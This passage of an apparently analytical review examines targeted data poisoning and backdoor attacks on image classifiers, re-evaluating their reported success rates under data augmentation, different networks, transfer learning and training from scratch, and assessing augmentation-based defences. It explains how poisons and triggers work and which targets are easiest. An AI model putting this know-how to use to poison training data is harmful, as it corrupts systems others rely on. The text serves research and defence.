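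The exact target image matters far more. Suppose an attacker wants a system to overlook their own red car. They can tune the poisons to a photograph of the car, but the system's camera will photograph it from another angle and in different light. Schwarzschild and colleagues couldn't photograph the objects in CIFAR-10 again, so they made the poisons for the original target and tested the victim model on the target's mirror image. Feature Collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%.

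Both attacks are built around the target's feature vector, and a mirrored picture generally has a different one. Convex Polytope may have held up better because its poisons surround a region of feature space instead of clustering around a point. But the geometry may not be the cause, because the two victims also differed. One retrained every layer of a small AlexNet, and the other retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18.

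Schwarzschild and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on what would happen with real photographs, because a flip is a simple change. This is plausible but not certain, since the victim networks in these baseline tests were trained without random flips. A network trained with flips would probably give an image and its mirror image more similar features, and the poisons might then carry over better. The test is also irrelevant when the attacker knows the exact input in advance, such as a file they will upload themselves. But these results are a serious problem for an attack whose target is a car on a street.

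### Some targets are much easier than others

When every trial uses a random target, the success rate is an average over targets. An attack that works 80% of the time on every image gets the same score as one that always works on four images out of five and never on the fifth, although the two pose very different threats.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, examined the variation between individual attacks that an average success rate hides. They used gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, against models trained from scratch. They targeted the first 100 airplane photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to have each one classified as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. For each attack, they poisoned 1% of the training images and trained eight victim models.

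The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded against all eight victims, while 17.44% succeeded against fewer than 40% of them, or three at most. With only eight trials per attack, some spread would appear even if all the targets were equally difficult. If every attack had a true success rate of 78.94%, the binomial formula gives about 15% succeeding against all eight victims and only about 1% against three or fewer. The real spread is far wider, so the targets do differ in difficulty.

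Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which targets are easy without running any attacks. They trained 100 networks on clean data from different random starting weights, for 40 passes each, and recorded after every pass whether the network classified the image correctly. The share of correct answers is their measure:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{networks}\times\text{passes}}=\frac{1}{4000}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\sum_{j=1}^{40}c_{ij}$$

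Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if network $i$ gave the target image its true label after pass $j$, and 0 otherwise. EPA, or ergodic prediction accuracy, measures how consistently clean networks classify the image correctly. The idea is that an image whose predicted label keeps changing during normal training lies near a decision boundary, so a few poisons can push it across.

Across three photographs of cars, the attack succeeded more often when clean networks were less likely to classify the photograph correctly. Clean networks classified the first correctly 99.88% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 22% of trials. They classified the second correctly 67.75% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 90% of trials. They classified the third correctly 2.75% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 71 of 72 trials.

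For the larger comparison, Xu and colleagues ran 72,000 attack trials on the 50 steadiest and 50 least steady test images of each class. The average success rate for steady images was as low as 47.28% in some classes, compared with 93.83% for unsteady ones. Among cats and dogs, the steady images were nearly as easy to attack as the unsteady ones.

### Are the easy targets ones the model already gets wrong?

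Some successes in the easy group may not be due to poisoning, since clean networks almost never recognize one of the cars. If a clean network already classifies a car as a truck, an attack meant to produce the label "truck" counts as a success even if the poison has no effect.

Xu and colleagues did screen for this in a later analysis. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and chosen label, at least one of the clean networks already gave the attacker's label at the end of its training. They describe removing these pairs for that analysis, but don't mention doing so for the comparison of steady and unsteady images. A rough calculation suggests that leaving them in would have raised the unsteady group's success rate only slightly. Even if all 1,135 pairs were among the 4,500 in that group and all counted as successes, the remaining pairs would still have succeeded about 92% of the time, assuming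 93.83% is the average for the whole group.

Two other results from Xu and colleagues show that mistakes clean networks already made can't account for most of the gap between steady and unsteady targets. In a transfer-learning test, they used only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Feature Collision succeeded on 28.4% of the unsteady targets and 1.2% of the steady ones. For Bullseye Polytope, the later version of Convex Polytope, the rates were 94.7% and 49.8%. They also used gradient matching to make networks classify airplanes as birds. The attack succeeded 46.8% of the time on the steadiest airplanes and 90.5% of the time on somewhat less steady ones that a clean network still recognized with more than 98% confidence.

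A successful attack matters less when the model already misclassifies the target. If the model labels a car as a truck before the attack, changing that label to "ship" replaces one wrong answer with another and does the victim little additional harm.

Steadiness is less reliable for picking out individual images than the comparison of extremes suggests. In the transfer-learning test, the targets on which Bullseye Polytope succeeded had an average steadiness of 0.589 ± 0.255, against 0.912 ± 0.148 for those on which it failed, so the two ranges overlap. Steadiness is also poor at ranking images that are about equally steady. A small test on eight images from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, seemed to support the measure, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it predicts significantly less well on that dataset. They suspect that clean networks' predictions change too much during training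 when there are so many classes. Their finding that targets vary widely in difficulty is therefore better supported than their method of telling them apart.

### Which targets should count?

Xu and colleagues want researchers to score attacks on the hardest targets. They argue that security is about the worst case, and that an attack that succeeds only on easy images poses little threat. They also found that adding more poisons doesn't make up for a hard target. On the ten steadiest images in one experiment, poisoning 5% of the training images instead of 1% raised the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. On the ten least steady, poisoning 0.1% was enough for a 70% success rate.

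A hard-target score would be a good way to compare attacks, since it leaves room for improvement where the average is already close to 100%. But it seems to be a poor estimate of danger, because an attacker who has a choice will take an easy target, and that is the defender's worst case. Shafahi and colleagues advised choosing easy targets in the first of the four papers, where low-confidence airplanes were easier to attack than random ones. Xu and colleagues partly accept the point, because they also want defenders to find their most vulnerable images and protect those first.

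An attacker's goal determines whether they can choose among targets. A retailer who wants a competitor's e-mail in the spam folder needs particular messages to go there, and if those are hard targets, an average success rate overstates the risk. A smuggler who wants any one of ten suitcases to pass a luggage scanner can pick the easiest. Xu and colleagues compare targets by finding the smallest single training step that would make a clean network give the wanted label, which takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong labels of a CIFAR-10 image. The smuggler would still need a network similar to the scanner's and, judging by the mirrored targets, a good idea of exactly how the suitcase will look on the scanner's screen.

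## Data augmentation and the choice of optimizer

An attacker usually can't control how the victim trains, even if they may be able to choose an easy target. Many victims use random crops and horizontal flips because these raise accuracy and take little computation, but none did in the four rebuilt experiments. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added crops and flips, every attack's success rate fell by at least 41 percentage points. They also concluded that models trained with SGD (stochastic gradient descent) are harder to poison than those trained with Adam, but their evidence for this is much weaker.

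### How a small shift can spoil a poison

A poison consists of many small pixel changes that the attacker has tuned together on one fixed grid. Suppose a filter in a network's first layer multiplies three neighbouring pixels by 1, −1 and 1 and adds the results. The attacker changes the first three pixels of a row by +2, −2 and +2, which raises the filter's output by 6. If a crop moves the picture one pixel to the right, the same three positions hold changes of 0, +2 and −2, which lower the output by 4.

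Networks apply each filter at many positions, so a shift sometimes only moves the response to another position. But many layers skip positions, including the first layer of the rebuilt Hidden Trigger victim, which moved its filters two pixels at a time. With that spacing, the filter's next position doesn't recover the lost response, because its output goes from +2 to −4.

Turner and colleagues used flips and "random crops of 2 pixels" in their own tests. If this means a crop can move the picture up to two pixels in any direction, there are 25 possible positions, and flips double that to 50 versions of each image, of which the attacker tuned the poison for only one.

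A 3-by-3 patch in the bottom right corner stays whole only if augmentation doesn't shift the image right or down, which happens 36% of the time. In the worst case, only one of its nine pixels remains. Half the time, a flip also moves the patch to the other side and mirrors it. During training, the patch is therefore whole and unflipped about 18% of the time, and it is also in the exact position the attacker will use at test time only 2% of the time.

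### The four attacks with crops and flips

Schwarzschild and colleagues added normalization and augmentation together, and tested the two triggerless attacks with both optimizers:

| Attack | Baseline | Normalization and augmentation, Adam | Normalization and augmentation, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 42% ± 4.9 | 51% ± 5.0 |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 37% ± 4.8 | 12% ± 3.3 |
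| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86% | not tested | 1% ± 5.0 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 69% | not tested | 11% ± 3.1 |

The main text of the study gives 19.09% for Convex Polytope with SGD instead of 12%. A rate from 100 trials has to be a whole percentage, so 19.09% must come from some other run (21 successes in 110 trials would give it). The attack lost most of its effect by either figure.

The Hidden Trigger result shows the effect of augmentation most clearly of the four. Its baseline victim already used normalized pixels and SGD, and the networks with and without augmentation have the same listed training settings. Augmentation therefore seems to be the only change, and the success rate fell by 58 points.

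It is less clear that crops and flips weakened the attacks by displacing the poisons. In three of the four experiments, the victim starts from a pretrained network and is then trained on poisoned data. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe adding augmentation to the pretraining but don't mention it for the later training. If they left it out there, crops and flips never moved the poisons in these three experiments, and the attacks would have weakened because the pretrained network was different. A network that has learned to give the same answer for shifted and mirrored pictures may respond less to the finely tuned pixel patterns that the attacker exploits. The Clean-Label Backdoor victim was trained from scratch, so that is the only experiment in which augmentation certainly acted on the poisons.

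### Does SGD make a model harder to poison?

Schwarzschild and colleagues write that SGD-trained models are "significantly harder to poison". The Convex Polytope results support this claim, since with augmentation in both cases, the attack's success rate was 25 points lower with SGD than with Adam, more than four times the standard error of the difference. Feature Collision's success rate was instead nine points higher with SGD, but the standard error of that difference is seven points, so there may be no effect. The two backdoor attacks provide no evidence either way, because their victim models were trained with SGD both before and after the change.

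Isolating the effect of the optimizer requires a victim trained with SGD and no augmentation, and an otherwise identical one trained with Adam. The researchers report no SGD run without augmentation for Feature Collision, but they may have done one by accident for Convex Polytope. Their list of trained CIFAR-10 networks gives only SGD settings for ResNet-18. If one of these networks was the baseline victim, the attack succeeded 88% of the time against an SGD-trained model, and the claim would not hold for the one attack that seems to support it. But the list also lacks the Adam-trained ResNet-18 that the 37% result appears to require, so it is probably incomplete and doesn't settle the question.

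The comparison is also hard to interpret because the small AlexNets trained with the two optimizers had different learning-rate schedules. One schedule halved the rate every 32 epochs, and the other divided it by ten after 100 and 150 epochs. The optimizer also seems to have changed only for pretraining, so SGD may have produced a different starting network without ever training on a poisoned example.

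### Were the augmented victims just better models?

Augmentation made the victims much more accurate on clean test images:

| Network | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.1% | 95.0% |
| Small AlexNet, Adam | 74.5% | 82.4% |
| Small AlexNet, SGD | not listed | 85.9% |
| Hidden Trigger AlexNet | 77.4% | 84.3% |

A more accurate model might be harder to poison for reasons unrelated to crops. Xu and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often on images that clean networks classify inconsistently, and a more accurate network probably has fewer of these. If so, the drop in success rates would reflect how weak the victim models were in the original tests, and any other way of training a more accurate model might lower the rates too.

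Some evidence suggests the opposite, however. Zhu and colleagues had found that networks that generalize well were easier to poison when the victim retrained only the last layer, the setting in which Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 88% to 12%. Feature Collision also worked at least as often on the small AlexNets trained with SGD as on those trained with Adam, even though the SGD networks were more accurate.

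Turner and colleagues had already tested the Clean-Label Backdoor more directly in 2018, comparing their one-corner and four-corner triggers on victim models trained with and without augmentation. Without augmentation, the two triggers worked about equally well, so the extra patches gave no real advantage in themselves. With augmentation, the one-corner trigger almost always failed, while the four-corner trigger worked for most labels. For the label "frog", it succeeded more than 80% of the time once the attacker had poisoned at least 300 of the 5,000 frog images.

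Augmentation raised the accuracy of these victim models from 87% to 92%, but the four-corner attack often worked better on the more accurate models. Turner and colleagues suggest that augmentation helped the attack by making the images harder to learn, which encourages the network to rely on the patch.

The rebuilt attack had a one-corner patch, so when Schwarzschild and colleagues added augmentation, they repeated a failure that the attack's inventors had already reported and fixed. The fall from 86% to 1% is a fair result for the one-corner version, but not for the version the inventors recommended against victims that train with augmentation.

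In their 2019 revision, Turner and colleagues found that even a faint four-corner patch, which changed pixel values by only 16 out of 255, worked against models trained with data augmentation, given at least 300 poisoned training images. Whenever the faint patch succeeded on more than 20% of test images, using the full-strength patch at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) later found a similar contrast when testing random rotations as well as crops and flips. These augmentations badly weakened attacks that used a fixed trigger, but did less harm to attacks whose trigger covered the whole image, and sometimes strengthened them.

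### Mixing images together

If small shifts can weaken an attack by accident, a victim might use stronger augmentation as a deliberate defence. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested several augmentation methods originally developed to improve accuracy.

Mixup trains on weighted averages of images, with labels averaged in the same way:

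$$\hat{x}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \hat{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i y_i$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, so if the victim averages a poison equally with one clean image, the poison's pixel changes shrink from, say, 16/255 to 8/255, or to 4/255 with three clean images. When only 1% of the training set is poisoned, the other images in the mixture are nearly always clean.

CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to area, so a picture that is three quarters ship and one quarter deer is labeled 75% ship and 25% deer. Cutout blacks out a random rectangle instead. MaxUp makes several augmented versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

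Borgnia and colleagues first tried mixup and CutMix on a simple backdoor, a 4-by-4 patch on correctly labelled images of one class. They averaged only four runs, but Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the test with 20:

| Victim's training | Success, 10% of the class patched | Success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy, whole class patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.6% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
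| Mixup | 23.9% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

When every image in a class carries the patch, the network learns to recognize the class by the patch alone. It then fails on ordinary images of that class, which make up a tenth of the test set, so accuracy falls. Mixup doesn't help because the patch is still visible in every mixture that includes the class. CutMix often cuts the patch out or pastes a piece of the image without it, so the network has to learn other features too. The four-run test had put the attack's success rate with CutMix at 36% instead of 14.1%, so averages over a few runs can be very inaccurate.

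The baseline's 94% accuracy with a tenth of the class patched suggests that the victims in this test already used crops and flips, since a ResNet-18 without augmentation reached only 87% in the Maryland study. If so, a plain patch on about 500 images succeeded nearly half the time despite ordinary augmentation, while the rebuilt Clean-Label Backdoor with 500 poisons hardly ever did. The plain patch was larger and, unlike the rebuilt one, didn't have to stay within 16/255 of the original pixels. The rebuilt patch's faintness may therefore also have contributed to the 1% result.

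The second test used the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew*, which Geiping and colleagues had designed for victims who train from scratch and use augmentation. The attacker could poison 1% of CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16/255. Borgnia and colleagues ran each version of the test 20 times, first with an attacker who didn't know about the defence and then with one who trained their own network with the same defence before making the poisons:

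| Victim's training | Unaware attacker | Adapted attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Noisy, clipped training steps | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

The last row is differentially private SGD, which limits how much any single image can change the model.

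With 20 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. CutMix, for example, probably doesn't lower an adapted attacker's success rate. But the 90% in the first row is far too high to be chance. Crops and flips had nearly stopped two of the four older attacks, but this one still worked almost every time.

The paper's title claims protection without a loss of accuracy, which is true of CutMix against the simple patch. An adapted gradient-matching attack succeeded at least 60% of the time against the augmentations that barely reduced accuracy. The two strongest augmentations reduced accuracy by about five and six points, and the adapted attack still succeeded more than half the time against four-image mixup. On ImageNet, where Borgnia and colleagues ran only ten trials per setting, two-image mixup lowered the success rate from 90%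 to 50%, and four-image mixup to 30%.

*DP-InstaHide* also covers the four attacks from the Maryland study, with 20 trials each:

| Attack | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 65% | 25% | 15% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 60% | 20% | 10% |

Two studies ranked the two triggerless attacks in opposite orders. With crops, flips and SGD, Feature Collision kept a 51% success rate and Convex Polytope fell to 12%, but with mixup, Feature Collision fell almost to zero and Convex Polytope stayed at 70%. Borgnia and colleagues explain that Feature Collision makes each poison separately, so each is easily disrupted, while Convex Polytope's poisons surround the target together. That is plausible for mixup, but it would predict the same order with crops and flips. The two studies may have applied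 augmentation at different stages of training, which could account for the reversal. Either way, an attack's resistance to one kind of augmentation is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

An attacker may find a way around any of these defences. *DP-InstaHide* therefore adds random noise to the mixed images, which gives a mathematical limit on how much a few training examples can affect the model. Borgnia and colleagues prove that mixing $k$ images makes this guarantee at least $k$ times stronger for the same amount of noise.

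### Poisoned images from a generator

Victims with few photographs can now use an image generator to make more. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that poison these extra images. Three of their six datasets had 100 photographs per class, and Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, supplied four new images for each photograph. The attacker poisoned a fifth of the images in one class, and the victims trained with SGD.

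Most older attacks failed in this test whether or not the victim used generated images. The Clean-Label Backdoor averaged a 2.4% success rate with poisoned photographs and 1.8% with poisoned generated images. Sleeper Agent, the hidden-trigger attack for victims who train from scratch, averaged 4.2% and 2.4%. Xiang and colleagues had tuned these attacks to keep their triggers invisible, which may have weakened them. The older attacks' success rates with photographs were too low for a further drop to show much about the effect of generated images. Two newer attacks, Narcissus and COMBAT, provide better evidence. Narcissus's average success rate fell from 25.3% to 18.4%, and COMBAT's fell from 22.7% to 7.9%.

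The paper's own attack had an average success rate of 71.7%, and reached 98.3% on the small CIFAR-10 dataset. It uses Stable Diffusion, which builds an image in a compressed form and gradually removes noise from it. Partway through, the attacker alters this compressed form with changes tuned to make a separate classifier give the chosen label, and the generator then finishes the image. The trigger is therefore part of the generated image rather than a pattern added to its pixels afterwards. When 20 people tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five, they were wrong about 80% of the time, as often as if they had guessed.

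Xiang and colleagues think pixel triggers fail on generated images because a clean network remains too confident about the true class, so training does little to make the victim network learn the trigger. Their measurements don't fit this explanation very well. On a dataset of pets, the clean network's average confidence was 0.29 for poisoned photographs and 0.30 for poisoned generated images, but COMBAT's success rate fell from 18% with photographs to 4% with generated images.

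The new attack also worked when the victim used a different network from the one the attacker had used for tuning. It succeeded at least 70% of the time in eight of nine combinations of dataset and network, and 50% in the ninth. But the attacker has to control the generated images, for example by supplying them to the victim, which someone who only posts doctored photographs on the web can't do.

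## Different networks, transfer learning and training from scratch

The four older attacks depend much more on which network the victim uses. Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the network in three tests. In the first, every victim used a ResNet-18. In the second, the attacker made the poisons on the baseline network, and the victim used a different design. In the third, the feature extractors came from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has equally small photographs in a hundred other classes.

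| Attack | Rebuilt baseline | ResNet-18 victim | Black-box victim | Extractor trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 4% | 4% | 16% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 88% (baseline) | 16% | 100% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86% | 80% | 86% (baseline) | 2% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 59% | 18% | 2% | 25% |

The entries marked "baseline" repeat the first column because Convex Polytope's victim already used ResNet-18 and the Clean-Label Backdoor's attacker never had access to the victim's network. In the black-box column, the Convex Polytope victim used MobileNetV2, a compact design, and the Feature Collision and Hidden Trigger victims used ResNet-18. Schwarzschild and colleagues give both 59% and 69% as the Hidden Trigger Backdoor's baseline, and the changes they list for these tests are relative to 59%.

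### Why a poison made on one network fails on another

Zhu and colleagues note that Feature Collision works if the target is closer to the poison, in feature space, than the poison is to the decision boundary. This follows from the last layer being linear. Suppose it computes a score $s(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)+b$ and outputs "ship" when the score is positive. Then

$$s(x_t)=s(x_p)+w\cdot\big(\phi(x_t)-\phi(x_p)\big)\;\ge\;s(x_p)-\|w\|_2\,\|\phi(x_t)-\phi(x_p)\|_2,$$

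so the target frog comes out as a ship whenever

$$\|\phi(x_t)-\phi(x_p)\|_2<\frac{s(x_p)}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The right-hand side is the poison's distance from the boundary. The attacker shrinks the left-hand side over hundreds or thousands of rounds, but only for their own $\phi$. In the victim's network, the poison may be no closer to the frog than any other ship is.

Networks trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses, and a small change to an image can often make several of them misclassify it. Attackers who alter images at test time regularly exploit this, which gives some reason to expect poisons to transfer between networks too. But Zhu and colleagues argue that a poisoner's job is harder. A test-time attacker doesn't know the network's decision boundary, but the boundary is fixed, and the attacker can often query the model and train a substitute on its outputs. A poisoner has to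 finish before the victim trains the network, when the boundary doesn't exist yet. A poison also has to match the target on hundreds of features at once, whereas a test-time attack only has to push one image across a boundary.

Convex Polytope should tolerate more disagreement between networks than Feature Collision. Suppose Feature Collision succeeds whenever the target is within some distance ρ of a single poison, and Convex Polytope succeeds whenever the target is within ρ of any point in the polytope. The region where Convex Polytope succeeds is then larger. The black-box rates of 16% for Convex Polytope and 4% for Feature Collision fit this argument but are a poor test of it, because the Feature Collision victim retrained every layer and the Convex Polytope victim retrained only the last one.

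The Clean-Label Backdoor doesn't need any of this, because its patch is visible to every network. Its success rate fell six points on ResNet-18, little more than one standard error.

### On which network did the attacker make the ResNet-18 poisons?

Schwarzschild and colleagues present the ResNet-18 test as evidence that the design of the victim's network matters. They reasonably point out that few real victims would use the small AlexNets or the narrow ResNet of the original papers. But they don't say which network the attacker used to make the poisons for this test, so the result is hard to interpret. If the attacker used an AlexNet, the poisons failed because they were made for the wrong network, but if the attacker used the ResNet-18 itself, they failed despite being made for the right one.

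The Hidden Trigger results suggest that the attacker in the first test used the victim's network, a ResNet-18. In the black-box test, the attacker made the poisons on the modified AlexNet, the victim used a ResNet-18, and the attack succeeded 2% of the time. If the first test had used the same pair of networks, it should have given about the same rate, but it gave 18%, a gap of at least two and a half standard errors. The attack's success rate in the first test still fell 41 points, even though the attacker probably had the victim's network. For Feature Collision, both tests gave 4%, so comparing them doesn't show which network the attacker used.

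One possible reason an attack fails on a network that the attacker has is the number of features the poison must match, which is 193 for the small AlexNet and 512 for a standard ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 is also more accurate, and its victims in the Feature Collision test could retrain every layer, which gives a stronger network more opportunity to separate the poisons from the target. The attack may also have run for too few rounds. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran it for at most 1,200 rounds in the Feature Collision baseline, while Shafahi and colleagues had used 12,000 to make a single poison for their small AlexNet. If the same limit applied to the ResNet-18, the poisons may not have reached the target's features.

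It can't be that ResNet-18 resists feature-based attacks in general. Convex Polytope succeeded 88% of the time against one.

### Making poisons on several networks at once

The 16% success rate for Convex Polytope is an unfair measure of the attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that its original paper doesn't consider black-box victims, but Zhu and colleagues designed the attack for that case, and their attacker used 18 substitute networks. The black-box test used only one, a ResNet-18, so it left out the variety of substitutes meant to help the attack work on unknown networks.

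In a further experiment, which included Feature Collision among the attacks, the victim models used frozen feature extractors trained on CIFAR-100. Only a new last layer was trained, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs, 250 from each class. The attacker could alter 250 of these photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8/255.

| Victim | Feature Collision, one network | Feature Collision, several | Convex Polytope, one network | Convex Polytope, several |
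|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 93% | 79% | 49% | 47% |
| Gray-box | 27% | 38% | 9% | 18% |
| Black-box | 17% | 69% | 5% | 37% |

Using several networks raised Feature Collision's success rate against black-box victims from 17% to 69%, but lowered it by 14 percentage points in the white-box case. The drop makes sense because a poison that has to collide with the target in several networks can't match it as closely in any one of them.

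The 69% needs heavy qualification, however, because all the poisons come from one class and the victim had only 250 images per class. An attacker with 250 poisons has therefore altered every ship in the training set, leaving the victim no ordinary ships to learn from. Using several networks raised the black-box rate from 5% to 33% with 100 poisons, and from 7% to 19.5% with 50. These are still real gains, but an attack that alters a fifth of a class and succeeds about one time in five is a much smaller threat.

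The order of the rows is also odd. A gray-box victim should be easier to attack than a black-box one, since the attacker knows its design, and it was when the attacker used one network. When the attacker used several, the black-box victims were easier, by 31 points for Feature Collision and 19 for Convex Polytope. The same reversal appears with 50 and 100 poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't say which networks the attacker used. They had three designs available in this experiment, the ResNet-18 given to the attacker and the two used by the black-box victims. If the attacker's set included the black-box designs, or even the victims' actual networks, the reversal would be easy to explain, but those victims would no longer be black-box. The 69% is best read as an upper limit until someone repeats the test with designs that the attacker has certainly never used.

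Aghakhani and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope on eight victim designs, two of which were not in the attacker's set. They reused Zhu and colleagues' set-up, with five poisons and 18 substitute networks of six designs. Averaged over all eight victim designs and all 90 pairs of classes, the attack succeeded 40.83% of the time. This is mostly a gray-box result, because the attacker also used the other six designs, though with different weights. Using ten poisons instead of five raised the success rate on frogs and ships from 42.5% to 57.75%.

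The overlap between the attacker's and the victim's training data matters at least as much as the number of networks. In most of these experiments, the attacker trained the substitutes on the same photographs as the victim's extractor. When they used training sets with no photographs in common, the success rates of Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope both fell to between 20% and 25%, even though the photographs came from the same collection and showed the same ten classes. An attacker can train on the same photographs if the victim downloads a network trained on a public dataset. If the victim is a company that trained its extractor on its own photographs, the lower figure seems the better guess.

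The same experiments suggest why Convex Polytope gains so little from a large number of poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues tracked the weights that the attack gives to its five poisons and found that they became unequal from the start, because the calculation favours poisons already near the target, so some poisons contribute little. Feature Collision moves each poison to the target separately, so each one adds to the effect. This could explain why it beat Convex Polytope in the table above, 93% to 49%, although it had always been the weaker attack in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

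### Was the original transfer learning really transfer?

Schwarzschild and colleagues object that none of the three papers claiming to study transfer learning did so properly, because the data for the two stages of training overlapped. In the Feature Collision experiment on CIFAR-10, the victim trained a network on the whole training set, then trained it further on the same set with poisons inserted. They say this amounts to an attacker who can alter the training data only for the last few passes through it. It is hard to think of a victim in that position. The victim in the rebuilt Hidden Trigger experiment also used the same 50,000 photographs in both stages.

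The objection is weaker for Convex Polytope. The original experiment trained the last layer on 500 photographs that had not been used to train the extractor, while the rebuilt version took them from the extractor's training data. The transfer in the original was still easy, because the extractor had already been trained on other photographs of the same classes, such as frogs and ships.

To simulate realistic transfer learning, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feature extractors on CIFAR-100, used them to make the poisons, and then trained victim models on CIFAR-10 with the same extractors. Only Convex Polytope improved on its baseline success rate, from 88% to 100%. Feature Collision fell from 92% to 16% and the Hidden Trigger Backdoor from 59% to 25%. The researchers write that every attack except the Clean-Label Backdoor did better this way, but the baseline comparison doesn't support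 that.

But the baselines are the wrong comparison for Feature Collision and the Hidden Trigger Backdoor, because their victims also changed from AlexNets to ResNet-18. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the two attacks' success rates had already fallen to 4% and 18%. Transfer raised those rates by 12 and seven points. The first increase is two to three standard errors and the second little more than one, so the Hidden Trigger attack may not have improved at all. Convex Polytope's increase is also doubtful, because the attack had succeeded in all 50 trials when Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated what seems to have been its baseline. The safest reading is that real transfer didn't protect the victims from these three attacks, and that the change of network caused most of the apparent drop in success rates.

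Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-100 extractors differently from the baseline ones, using normalization, crops and flips, and apparently SGD. That combination had cut Convex Polytope's success rate to 12% with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but the attack succeeded every time with the CIFAR-100 extractors. So augmented pretraining doesn't stop the attack by itself, and its effect seems to depend on whether the extractor learned the victim's classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with augmentation classifies 95% of the test images correctly and has learned features that separate frogs widely from ships. An extractor trained on a hundred other classes never had to separate the two, so the attacker may have less distance to cover between them in feature space. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, victims whose classes are new to the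 network are the easiest to poison, and they are also the ones who most need transfer learning.

The Clean-Label Backdoor's 2% success rate is easier to explain. The attack was designed for victims who train from scratch. An extractor trained on clean photographs is unlikely to have a feature for the patch, so if the victim freezes that extractor, the last layer has very little from which to learn the trigger.

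Aghakhani and colleagues used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and made poisons so that the victim would classify a particular car as a frog. The cars came from a separate collection of photographs of cars on a turntable. The victims retrained every layer, and both attacks matched features at several depths of the network. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 51% of the time and Convex Polytope 34%, measured on pictures of the car from angles that the attacker hadn't used. The researchers had kept only the 14 cars that clean networks classified correctly more than 90% of the time, so the targets weren't especially easy to misclassify.

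### What goes wrong when the victim trains from scratch

Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the network on which the attacker makes the poisons, and $\theta(\Delta)$, as before, for the weights that the victim's training produces from the poisoned data. A feature-based attack makes

$$\|\phi_{\theta_0}(x_p)-\phi_{\theta_0}(x_t)\|_2$$

small, but the outcome depends on $\phi_{\theta(\Delta)}$. A white-box victim with a frozen extractor uses $\phi_{\theta_0}$ itself, so the attacker has optimized the right quantity. A victim who fine-tunes every layer starts at $\theta_0$ and moves away from it. A victim who trains from scratch starts from random weights and has no reason to end up near $\theta_0$.

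Training from scratch weakens the attack in two ways. The victim's feature extractor differs from the attacker's, as it would for any black-box victim. The extractor also trains on the poisons, and because they are correctly labeled as ships, it learns to group them with the other ships again, as happens when a victim fine-tunes every layer.

The experiment with 250 poisons lets us separate these two effects, because Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran it on victims who retrained every layer. These are the rates for Feature Collision poisons made on one network:

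| Victim's starting network | Extractor frozen | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own | 93% | 32% |
| Same design, different weights | 27% | 11% |
| Different design | 17% | 14% |

Changing only the weights cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 27%. Keeping the attacker's network but letting it learn from the poisons cut it to 32%. Making both changes cut it to 11%. Training from scratch takes both changes further, since the network inherits no features and learns from the poisons for 200 passes instead of 40. In the study's from-scratch test, Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and the Hidden Trigger Backdoor all stayed below 3%.

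In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues describe the earlier attacks as hand-crafted heuristics. Bringing two feature vectors together is a sensible heuristic in transfer learning, where the victim's features already exist. If the victim trains from scratch, the attacker has to craft the poisons without knowing which features the victim will learn.

However, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials against victims trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a collection of images in 200 classes. This surprised Aghakhani and colleagues, who had designed the attack for transfer learning. Networks trained on the same photographs may sometimes learn features similar enough for the poisons to work, but none of these papers shows why the attack worked on TinyImageNet and hardly ever on CIFAR-10.

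### Is it fair to test these attacks from scratch?

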